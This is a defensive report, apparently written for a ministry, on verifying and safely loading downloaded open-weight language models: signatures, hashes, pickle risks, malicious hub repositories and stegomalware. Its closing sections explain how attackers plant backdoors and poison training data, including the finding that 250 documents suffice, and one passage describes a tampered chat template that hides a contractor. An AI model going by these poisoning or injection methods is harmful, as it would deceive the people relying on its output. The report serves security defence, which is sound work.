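Training data disclosures are harder to use. Many developers name only broad categories, such as web pages and computer code, and even a complete list would be an unverified claim. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), there is still no efficient way to bind a model cryptographically to a record of its training data, so checks on the model alone may miss poisoned data.

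Published evaluations usually come from the model's developer. The ministry should check that the results are for the exact version it plans to run, because a score for the original may not apply to a compressed copy. A specific stated limitation, such as lower accuracy on very long documents, is more useful to the ministry than a general warning that the model can make mistakes.

Good documentation mainly shows that a developer is careful and candid. It does little to rule out a deliberate attacker, who can also write a thorough model card (the description that accompanies a model on a hub). Popularity isn't much better evidence, and Oxford warns staff not to treat high download numbers as a sign of safety.

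Oxford's checklist is stricter than ASD's advice. It tells staff not to proceed unless they can trace where the model came from and what its developer trained it on. Taken literally, that would rule out most open-weight models, because their developers keep the training data secret. ANSSI's advice to audit a model from an untrusted third party or keep it out of critical applications seems more workable. The ministry could accept a model with undisclosed training data for a summarising tool whose output officials check against the source, but refuse it for a more critical job.

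ANSSI recommends that organisations map the external libraries and modules in an AI system and assess how far they trust each one (R3), and do the same for external data sources, such as training and test sets (R4). Downloaded weights are neither a library nor a dataset, so neither recommendation clearly covers them. This small gap is probably unintended, since ANSSI warns elsewhere in the guide about models trained by third parties. The ministry should add the weights to the list it makes under R3.

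### The change in ASD's wording

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has changed how it describes downloaded models. The introduction to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the October version of its supply chain guidance, warned that pre-trained open-source models and datasets from public websites can make supply chain risks "more pronounced". The March 2026 version, which seven other agencies co-sealed, no longer has that sentence. It calls pre-trained models and outside datasets beneficial, but warns that they may already be compromised and can carry supply chain risks. The new warning applies to any pre-trained model, whether or not its weights are public.

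The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has not explained the change. Its change log, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists only "Clarifications" for the introduction. The log also omits another addition in the March version, the advice to keep a registry of approved models. So the log doesn't show whether ASD or its partners now consider open models less risky.

The practical advice remained at least as strict. Both versions tell readers to treat web content as untrusted, and in March ASD added advice to obtain AIBOMs and to look for disclosed training data and evaluations. The "more pronounced" sentence comes from the superseded version and no longer represents ASD's current guidance.

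### Original releases and derivative models

Suppose the ministry finds three candidates on Hugging Face. The first is the developer's release, which stores each weight in 16 bits. The second is a volunteer's copy of that release, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it fits on one graphics processor. The third is a fine-tuned version from an account nobody at the ministry recognises, which advertises it as better at summarising legal texts.

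The ministry's findings about the developer apply only to the original release. Compression rewrites nearly all the numbers in the files, so the developer's hashes and signature won't match the volunteer's copy even if the volunteer acted honestly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on models compressed this way, calls this a "verifiability gap".

The ministry can close the gap by downloading the original and compressing it itself, which takes far less computing power than training. It would record the hashes of the original and the result, along with the compression tool's name, version and settings. The ministry can't recreate the fine-tuned version in the same way, because it doesn't have the data that the unknown account used. To use that version, it would have to assess the account as a developer, as well as the developer of the base model. Better legal summaries would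 have to be very valuable to justify this extra work, so the ministry should probably choose the original.

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If the ministry tested a model for two weeks and then found it was somebody's modified copy, it would have to start again. For a model without a signature, the two companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk. That seems a sensible compromise, because refusing every unsigned model would leave the ministry with far fewer to choose from.

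### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which software usually displays as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a 140-gigabyte model gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash as an existing one.

The developer computes a hash for each file and publishes the hashes. The ministry downloads the files, computes their hashes with the same function and compares the results with the published ones. If they match, the ministry has the same bytes that the developer hashed. A disk that reads 500 megabytes a second can read 140 gigabytes in under five minutes, so there is little reason to skip the check.

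But if the developer publishes the hashes only on the hub, an attacker who takes over the developer's hub account can replace both the files and the hashes, and the hash check will still pass. If the developer also published the hashes on its own website, the attacker would have to break into two systems.

A digital signature solves more of this problem by tying the files to a key:

1. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
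2. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash.
3. The ministry's software uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash, and recomputes the hash from the downloaded file.

An attacker who changes the file can't produce a valid new signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves that a holder of the key signed this exact file. The ministry still has to confirm that the public key is the developer's and assume that nobody has stolen the private key.

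Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets developers sign files without guarding a private key for years. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore confirms the signer's identity through OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in with an existing account, and records identities and signatures in a log that verifiers consult. The ministry can therefore require a signature from a particular account at the developer. The developer can also search the log for signatures it never made, although an attacker who hijacks the account could still sign a bad file before anyone notices.

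None of these methods detects problems introduced before a model was published. For models, the Australian Cyber Security Centre refers readers to its advice on data, where it says that verification "only verifies integrity against the source". If poisoned training data has given a model a backdoor, the developer may sign the weights in good faith, and every copy will pass verification. The centre mentions lineage tracking, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, but describes it as still in development.

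In R20, ANSSI asks organisations to protect the trained model's files and the scripts, binaries and other files the system needs, and to check regularly that nobody has altered them. ANSSI doesn't name a method for this check, though it suggests checking a signature or hash for training data (R19). It also doesn't ask organisations to compare their copy with the developer's published version, so an organisation could follow R20 with a copy that was already bad when it arrived. ASD's advice to validate models "at the point of retrieval" covers this, so the ministry needs to follow both.

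### Signing the whole folder

Publishers often sign a model's weights or packaged software but keep changing the unsigned templates and metadata files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how an attacker can tamper with those files and leave every signature valid. The attack fails if the defender signs the entire release and verifies it when the model runs, but *Conjunctive Poisoning* notes that open model hubs rarely work this way.

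The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a signing format that can cover the whole folder. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signing tool lists all the files in the release, including weights, configuration and tokeniser, with a hash for each, and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Signers can use a certificate, a simple key pair or Sigstore.

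The free verification tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, checks the signature on the list of file hashes, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. A changed chat template therefore fails the check, just as changed weights would, if the signer included the template in the list.

Adoption has started with a few large publishers. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, making NGC the first major hub to do so. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's hub Kaggle is also adopting it. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, where the ministry is most likely to look. It should expect many models there to be unsigned.

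The signer may not be the model's developer. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check proves that they have the files NVIDIA published. They still have to trust that NVIDIA took the right files from Meta, which is probably a safe assumption.

Users also have to run the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, says adoption by publishers is real but enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". It mentions one tool that automates the check by verifying the model before the program that serves it can start. Red Hat ships a version of this tool. The ministry would benefit from something similar, because staff in a hurry may skip a manual check.

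### Registries and bills of materials

Once the ministry has verified a model, it needs a record of what it approved. ASD recommends a model registry, which is an internal list of the specific versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. It says each new version should go through the same process. The registry could use the entries in the University of Oxford's checklist, which include the model's owner within the organisation, its approved use and version, a risk rating and a review date. Oxford also tells staff not to use a floating reference such as "latest" in production, because the model behind it can change without approval. The ministry should also restrict its servers to the approved copies, because a registry does little if engineers can still load any model from the hub with one command.

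An AIBOM records more about each model and the system around it. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components that helps an organisation work out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its software. CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). ASD now tells organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM or equivalent documentation, and to choose models that come with one.

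The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have worked out what such a record should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and then a detailed list of minimum elements in May 2026 (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list groups these elements into seven clusters, which cover the record itself, the AI system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. ANSSI, the BSI, the NCSC and the Cyber Centre's parent organisation published the list jointly. Australia isn't in the G7, but ASD recommends AIBOMs in its own guidance, so all five agencies have endorsed the idea.

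The cluster on models has 13 elements, including the model's producer, version, hash, hash algorithm and licence, and whether its weights, architecture, data or training are open. The description should also give the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. For the ministry's unknown legal summariser, an accurate lineage entry would name the base model and everyone who modified it.

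The G7 list has weaknesses as a check on downloaded files. The group's example for the hash entry is "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a supplier could hash the weights and leave out the chat template. Whoever writes the AIBOM can enter "unknown" if they don't have the file. The elements are voluntary, and the group says an AIBOM isn't sufficient by itself and needs to connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A supplier can sign its AIBOM, but the signature only proves who wrote it.

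If the developer provides no AIBOM, the ministry can write its own, since the group treats the record's author and the model's producer as separate roles. If the developer releases only the weights, much of the dataset cluster would stay empty. The empty entries would still show next year's reviewer what the ministry could not find out.

The inference server and its libraries also need an ordinary SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), whose listed co-authors include ASD, the Cyber Centre, ANSSI and the BSI, updated the general requirements in July. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the new entries include a hash for each component and a signature by the record's author. These additions bring the general SBOM closer to the G7's list.

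### Reproducible builds

ASD's advice on reproducible builds is attractive in principle because it lets users check an earlier stage of the model's production than a hash or signature can. If users built the model themselves and its checksum matched the published one, they would know that the weights came from the developer's components, which they could then inspect for tampering.

A release of weights alone lacks the main components, the training data and code, but publishing those wouldn't be enough for the ministry either. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta reported for Llama 3, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A server with eight graphics processors, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 62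 years to perform them.

The checksum might not match even then, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the rounding, and the tiny differences build up over a long training run. To prevent this, the developer would have had to fix the order of every step from the start.

ASD also compares a reproducible build to an SBOM, which is misleading because an SBOM lists components but doesn't supply them. ASD expects AIBOMs to help with reproducible builds in future. They may help users identify a dataset, but they won't give anyone access to a secret one.

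The advice is more useful for the steps after training. If the ministry compresses the original weights, two staff members can do it separately with the same tool and settings, then compare the hashes. A match makes it much less likely that either secretly made a change. Some compression methods give slightly different results on different hardware, so staff would need to investigate a mismatch before drawing conclusions.

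### Pinning the 70-billion-parameter model

The ministry chooses the developer's original release, whose 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes. If the developer has split them into files of just under 5 gigabytes, the folder contains about thirty weight files, plus an index, the configuration, the tokeniser and the chat template. Hubs may list slightly different sizes for the same model. For example, NVIDIA lists its signed copy of Llama 3.1 at 131.43 GB, which is about 141 billion bytes if the catalogue counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. A difference like that is not a sign of tampering, which the ministry can check for by comparing hashes.

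The ministry can then verify and record its copy as follows:

1. Staff start from the developer's own website, follow its link to the hub and write down the full commit ID of the release. On Hugging Face this ID identifies one exact state of the folder, whereas the name "main" normally refers to the most recent one.
2. They download that commit to an isolated machine and leave the files unopened.
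3. They verify the developer's signature. If there isn't one, they compare the hashes with published values, preferably from somewhere other than the hub, and enter the missing signature in the registry as an open risk.
4. They compute a SHA-256 hash for every file, including the tokeniser and chat template, and save the results as a list.
5. They sign the list with the ministry's own key and keep that key away from the inference server, so that an intruder there can't alter the model and sign a new list to match.
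6. They set up the server to check the list whenever it loads the model, and to stop if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

The table shows how these steps would deal with different kinds of substitution.

| What happens | Do the checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| The download damages a weight file | Yes, if the developer published hashes or a signature |
| The developer uploads a new version under the same name | Yes, because the ministry asks for a fixed commit ID |
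| An intruder changes the weights on the ministry's server | Yes, the next time the server loads the model |
| An intruder changes only the chat template or tokeniser | Yes, but only because the list includes those files |
| An intruder adds a new file to the folder | Yes, if the server rejects files that aren't on the list |
| The hub delivers altered files with matching hashes | Only with the developer's signature or hashes from elsewhere |
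| An attacker hijacks the developer's hub account before the download | Only with a signature whose key the attacker doesn't have, or hashes from elsewhere |
| An attacker steals the developer's signing key | No |
| Staff pick a derivative model by mistake | Not by comparing hashes with the derivative's own page, which will match |
| Somebody poisons the model before the developer publishes it | No |

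The chat template is the easiest of these files to overlook. If an intruder added a line instructing the model to omit any mention of a certain contractor, every summary would follow that instruction without staff seeing it, and all 140 gigabytes of weights would still match their hashes. Also recording a hash for the template, which is only a few kilobytes, prevents this.

The list of hashes doesn't cover settings outside the folder. Some inference servers let an administrator supply a different chat template at start-up, in which case the original file stays on the disk and passes the check but has no effect. The ministry should therefore also hash the server's start-up scripts and configuration, as R20 implies by covering all the files an AI system needs.

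## Loading a model file without running hostile code

The ministry has a verified copy of the model on an isolated machine, but nobody has opened it yet. Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and the loading software runs those instructions when it opens the file. A verified file can still contain harmful instructions, because a valid signature only shows who approved it.

### How a pickle file runs code

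Pickle is the standard tool for saving objects in Python, the programming language that most AI developers use. A model in memory may consist of hundreds of arrays of numbers, each with a name, a shape and a level of precision. To save the model to disk, a program has to serialise it, which means converting it into a sequence of bytes. Pickle does this by writing instructions for rebuilding the objects.

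The recipe is a series of short instructions, or opcodes, which Python carries out in order. Some put a number or a piece of text into temporary storage, or combine stored items into a list. One opcode imports a function by name from the software on the machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, relies on these two opcodes, and its files name the PyTorch function that assembles an array and supply the details of each one.

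By default, Python doesn't restrict which functions a pickle file can name. An attacker can therefore name one that runs operating system commands, and Python will call it. The command runs with the same access as the person or service that loaded the model. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the user may not notice the attack.

A model file can run hidden code even if the file is invalid. The security company ReversingLabs made two harmless test files that differed by one byte, one valid and the other broken just before its end. Python ran the hidden command in both and reported an error for the broken one only afterwards. Staff who see a loading error should therefore not assume that no code ran.

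ReversingLabs explains that PyTorch's traditional format is essentially a compressed pickle file, so a weakness in a general Python tool became a problem for AI models. Python's documentation warns people not to open pickle files they don't trust. But model hubs exist so that strangers can share files, and ReversingLabs thinks many developers accept the risk because pickle is simple and quick to use.

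### What safetensors protects

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only arrays and a text header describing them. The first eight bytes of the file give the header's length. The header lists each array's name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions in the file, and may also contain free-text notes. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

If the header lists an array of 8,192 by 8,192 weights at two bytes each, the array must take up exactly 134,217,728 bytes. The loader checks that the start and end positions are that far apart, then copies the bytes into memory. The format has no way to import or call a function, so an attacker who controls the whole file can choose bad weights, which may give the model a backdoor, but can't tell the machine to run a command.

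This protection depends on the loader having no serious bugs. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. The library is small, which makes it easier to audit than a general tool like pickle.

Safetensors covers only the weights, however, and a model folder can contain several other things that run:

- **Loader scripts.** Some publishers include a program that sets up the model and tell users to start it. It can do anything the user can do, whatever format the weights are in.
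- **Custom model code.** Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, normally refuses to run Python code from a model's folder. Users can override this with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The configuration file can also point to code in a different repository, which the ministry's hashes of its own folder wouldn't cover.
- **Chat templates.** Templates use a restricted programming language, and the software that runs them has to enforce the restrictions. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a tool for running compressed models, fixed a flaw that let a malicious template run commands on the user's machine.
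- **Dependencies.** A model may need extra libraries, and installing a library can run code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it also got cryptocurrency mining malware.

### The agencies' rules on file formats

In recommendation R6, ANSSI advises using secure formats such as safetensors and says that insecure ones such as pickle "should be forbidden". It prefers formats that strictly separate a model's parameters from executable code, because formats with functions for loading serialised objects may let a file run arbitrary code. R6 is a general recommendation, so it covers models that an organisation trains or fine-tunes as well as those it downloads.

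The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends non-executable weight formats or immutable graph formats, which describe a model's calculations in a fixed form. It also recommends safe loading settings such as "weight-only", which lets PyTorch read a pickle file but refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. The centre says these methods rarely have significant downsides and tells organisations to use them where possible.

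An organisation that loads pickle files with the weight-only setting would therefore follow the Australian advice but not R6. ANSSI's rule seems safer, because the setting works only if PyTorch enforces its list correctly. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a critical flaw that let a malicious file run code even with the setting on. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6 fixed it and made weight-only loading the default. Safetensors files avoid this kind of failure because they contain no function calls to filter.

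Australian government agencies have less choice than the supply chain guidance suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate tells them to keep AI models in a file format that can't run code (control ISM-2072 in *Guidelines for software development*, 2026, a chapter of the Information Security Manual). The control applies to systems at every level, from non-classified to top secret, and makes no exception for weight-only loading. An agency that keeps its model in pickle format therefore probably doesn't meet it.

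The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) introduced this control in its *September 2025 changes* (2025). It reworded the control without changing its intent in its *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025), and added ISM-2086, on verifying the source and integrity of models, structures and weights. In these change lists, ASD describes each new control as a recommendation, even though the manual binds government agencies.

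Two older controls for software in general are also relevant. ISM-2058 covers validating serialised data before a program rebuilds objects from it. ISM-2059 restricts file uploads and other input to specific types, and has organisations scan them for malicious content before anyone opens, runs or stores them. An agency can validate a safetensors header with simple arithmetic, but validating a pickle file is much harder because it means working out what the file's instructions would do without running them.

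The NCSC, the Cyber Centre and the BSI have each signed at least one joint text that recommends secure formats. The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, which the agencies of all five countries signed, advise developers to treat third-party models and serialised weights as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them on import. The agencies therefore agree on the general approach and differ mainly on whether pickle is ever acceptable.

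### Malicious files on Hugging Face

In January 2025 ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code at the start of their pickle files. The code connected the victim's machine to a server from which an attacker could send it commands. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours.

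The scanner, Picklescan, probably missed them because the attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way. ReversingLabs also found that Picklescan couldn't properly scan broken pickle files. It checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs a file's instructions as it reads them. Hugging Face later changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

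These two models posed little danger to ordinary users, because the unusual compression also stopped PyTorch's default loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign. They are therefore better evidence about how well the scanner works than about how often attackers succeed.

Picklescan's more basic weakness is that it looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker only has to find a dangerous function that the list omits. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at another security company, Checkmarx, had already found some. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a similar test that September, in which the company uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face and the hub's scanners didn't detect it. When opened, the file could download a model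 of the attacker's choice and load it in place of the original.

An attack in May 2026 didn't depend on pickle. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), somebody copied the description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release, almost word for word into a repository under a different account. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it without showing a window.

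On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. The script fetched its command from elsewhere, so a scan of the repository would not have found the malware itself. This also let the attacker change the malware without touching the repository.

The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, which suggested they were generated automatically. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were, and HiddenLayer doesn't estimate that number.

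HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical loader in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, about two weeks earlier. Five had "GGUF" in their names. GGUF is a popular format for compressed models and, like safetensors, holds data rather than programs, so someone who checked only the weight format could have accepted these repositories.

The ministry's practice of starting from the developer's own website would have avoided the fake OpenAI release, but a ban on pickle alone would not have. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every password and access key stored there.

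### How hubs screen uploads, and who owns the largest one

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face said it could ban pickle files, do nothing about them or try to make them safer, and it chose the last option. It accepts the files, scans them and puts a small warning tag beside those that look unsafe. By 2025 it was also showing results from the antivirus program ClamAV and from scanners made by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. But an engineer who downloads a model from the command line may never see the web page where the tags appear.

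Screening didn't keep the malicious repositories described above off the hub, and outside researchers reported them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face responded quickly to the January 2025 report, but removing a file doesn't help people who have already run it. The hub holds more than three million models, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, so nobody could inspect them all by hand. An organisation should treat the lack of a warning tag as weak evidence that a file is safe.

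In September 2026 NVIDIA confirmed an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, subject to regulatory approval. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

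NVIDIA has promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and to improve its safety, according to TechRadar. It already signs the models in its own catalogue, so it might bring more signing to Hugging Face, but it hasn't yet had the chance to make changes. It also publishes more than 500 models on the hub, so it has an interest in how the site ranks and labels competing models. The ministry can load its model without resolving these questions, because its verified copy will stay the same whoever owns the hub.

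### Judging a model scanner

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests model scanners as one possible tool but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". Published tests support this warning. The Centre tells users to assess scanners themselves before relying on them.

*SafePickle* (2026) compares scanners on 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face. The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Four existing tools (ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal) scored between 7.23% and 62.75%. The method proposed in the paper, which looks for patterns in a file's instructions without running them, scored 90.01%.

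The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the method did so well on a collection the researchers built themselves. On files from an earlier project called PickleBall, their method scored 81.22%, against 76.09% for PickleBall's own method. Even a scanner that scored 90% could miss one in ten malicious files and be wrong in one in ten of its alarms.

Few organisations can test a scanner as thoroughly as this, since they would need a large set of malicious models that the scanner's makers hadn't seen. The ministry can still do a simple check by making a pickle file that only writes a line of text to the disk, as ReversingLabs did, and seeing whether the scanner flags it. It can then damage the end of the file and scan it again. A scanner that reports only an error for the damaged file may still be usable, as long as the ministry rejects every file that causes an error.

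A clean scan adds little for a folder that contains only safetensors weights and plain data, because the weights can't run code. Scanning is more useful for finding an unexpected pickle file or a script containing known malware. A clean scan shouldn't persuade the ministry to accept a format it would otherwise refuse.

### Malware hidden in the weights

An attacker can also hide a program inside the weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this "stegomalware" and warns that antivirus software may not check a model's weights or metadata. The method works because small changes to a weight rarely affect the model's performance. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the last bit of a weight normally alters its value by less than 1%.

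A model with 70 billion weights could hold 8.75 gigabytes of hidden data in the last bits of its weights. The password-stealing program that HiddenLayer analysed was 1,125,478 bytes, or about 9 million bits. An attacker could spread it over roughly one weight in every 7,800, and the model would very likely work as well as before.

A program hidden in a model's weights can't start by itself. When the model runs, the processor multiplies and adds the weights as numbers and doesn't execute them as instructions. Another program has to extract the hidden bits, reassemble them and run the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that loading or running a malicious model "could allow reconstruction and execution of malicious code". This can happen if the model comes with a pickle file, loader script or custom code that does the extraction, or if the attacker already has a program on the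 machine. Loading a safetensors file with sound software isn't enough to start the hidden program.

This makes hidden malware a minor practical threat for most organisations. An attacker who can run an extraction program can usually download the malware instead, as the fake OpenAI repository did. Hiding it in the weights may get it past antivirus software, and also works on a machine with no internet connection. An attacker might therefore try this on the ministry's closed network, but would still have to get the extraction program in.

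The centre says pruning (removing some weights), compression and fine-tuning can break up embedded malware, but often reduce the model's performance. These methods may also fail if the attacker stored the malware with enough redundancy to survive the changes. Keeping unapproved code off the machine is a better use of the ministry's time.

### The ministry's loading procedure

The ministry first loads the model on a separate machine with no network connection, saved passwords or access to shared drives. Staff use a disk to copy the verified folder to this machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar quarantine for outside datasets, and it works equally well for models. ANSSI recommends separate networks, servers, storage and accounts for the training, deployment and production environments (R12), so this machine should share no credentials with the live service.

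Before loading anything, staff sort the files by type. File names can be misleading, so staff also check that each weight file has a valid safetensors header.

| What is in the folder | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| Safetensors weights and their index | Accepts them |
| Configuration and tokeniser files | Accepts them if they are plain data and don't refer to outside code |
| Chat template | Reads it in a text editor and accepts it if it only arranges the conversation |
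| Weights in pickle-based formats | Removes them |
| Python code that the model can run without | Removes it |
| Python code that the model needs | Refuses the model or reviews the code first |
| Installers, batch files and other programs | Rejects the folder until the developer explains them |
| Anything staff don't recognise | Removes it |

Pickle files in an official release aren't necessarily suspicious. Meta's repositories for Llama 3, for example, include a second copy of the weights in PyTorch's older format. The ministry doesn't need both copies, and deleting the pickle copy prevents anyone from loading it by accident. Staff then make and sign a new list of hashes for the remaining files, because the server would stop if files on its list were missing.

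By default, the ministry refuses custom code and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. The main inference servers later add built-in support for many models with unusual designs, so waiting a few weeks may solve the problem. If the ministry can't wait, two developers should read the code, including any that the configuration file fetches from another repository. They should also run the automated tests that ANSSI recommends for source code (R5). They shouldn't rely on function names, because in the fake OpenAI repository, the function that fetched and ran the attacker's command was named as if it verified a checksum.

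The ministry installs the inference server and its libraries from its own approved sources, at fixed versions, and ignores any installation script in the model's folder. It loads the model under an account that has no administrator rights and can read the folder but not change it. Staff record any attempt to start another program or open a network connection. Loading an ordinary model requires neither, but the inference server may start some processes of its own. Staff can identify these by first loading a model they already trust.

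The ministry can't conclude that the files are harmless just because nothing suspicious happens. The malware in the May 2026 attack looked for signs of virtual machines and analysis tools, and other malware may wait before acting. The isolated machine mainly limits the damage if the earlier checks missed something, so staff should wipe it after each new model.

Some older models exist only in pickle. The ministry should normally choose a different one, as there are plenty of alternatives for a summarising tool. If it has a strong reason to keep such a model, staff can open the file once on the isolated machine, using a current version of PyTorch and weight-only loading, and save the weights as safetensors. They then copy only the new file out, check its header on another machine and record its original in the registry. The conversion would still break ANSSI's rule, but the live service would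 never open a pickle file.

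## Testing for backdoors and poisoned behaviour

The ministry's model has loaded on the isolated machine without running hostile code, and its hashes match the developer's, but the ministry still doesn't know how the model will behave. Somebody may have tampered with it before the developer published the files. The harmful behaviour would then be in the weights and would appear only when the model answers a request.

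### What the agencies warn about

The Australian Cyber Security Centre divides malicious changes to a model, which it calls model poisoning, into three kinds. Availability poisoning makes the model perform worse overall. Targeted poisoning adds a bias or makes the model worse on particular subjects or types of data. Backdoor poisoning hides a trigger in the model, which behaves abnormally only when the trigger appears in its input.

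Staff at the ministry would probably notice availability poisoning within days, because the summaries would be bad. Targeted poisoning might make the model play down complaints about one supplier, which somebody could eventually notice. A backdoor might make the model leave the penalty clauses out of its summary whenever a draft contract contains a certain phrase. A dishonest supplier would put the phrase in its own draft, and the summaries of other contracts would be fine.

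ANSSI classes backdoors as "infection attacks". It describes one attacker who poisons a training data source, and another who breaks into the development environment and alters the model's parameters directly. It advises auditing a model from an untrusted third party, or keeping it out of critical applications, to address the same danger.

ANSSI's recommendation R23, on audits before a system goes live, suggests penetration tests of the servers and databases, security tests of the organisation's own code, automated tests for AI-specific attacks, and manual tests in which auditors try more sophisticated attacks. Its examples of AI-specific attacks are adversarial queries (inputs designed to mislead the model) and model extraction (stealing the model by querying it). Backdoors aren't among them, so an auditor could reasonably complete R23 without looking for one. The ministry should explicitly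 ask for backdoor testing in the audit contract.

Germany's BSI treats poisoning as one of the main types of attack on language models, alongside manipulated inputs and attempts to extract private data. But neither the BSI nor any other agency has a test that can show a downloaded language model is free of backdoors. ANSSI's advice to keep such models out of critical applications is therefore more dependable than its advice to audit them, because it limits the damage even if the audit misses a backdoor.

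### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, software shows the model many examples and adjusts its weights to make the desired answers more likely. An attacker who wants a backdoor adds examples in which a trigger comes before the attacker's preferred answer. The model learns to give that answer when it sees the trigger, while the ordinary examples still teach it to behave normally otherwise. *BackdoorLLM* (2025), a set of standard tests for these attacks, calls this normal behaviour central to their secrecy.

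A backdoor's trigger can be an odd word, a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that need several triggers at once, which makes accidental activation much rarer. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the attacker spread pieces of a trigger across a conversation.

Ordinary tests miss all of these backdoors for the same reason, which is that they almost never contain the trigger.

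### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker would have to place far more text to reach the same share of a larger collection. In October 2025, a joint team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption that larger models require more poisoned text.

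In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to try to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The gibberish output was measured by its perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 was considered enough to show noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

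The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens would have had to place 260 million. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, so placing 250 documents on the public web seems quite feasible.

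The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more.

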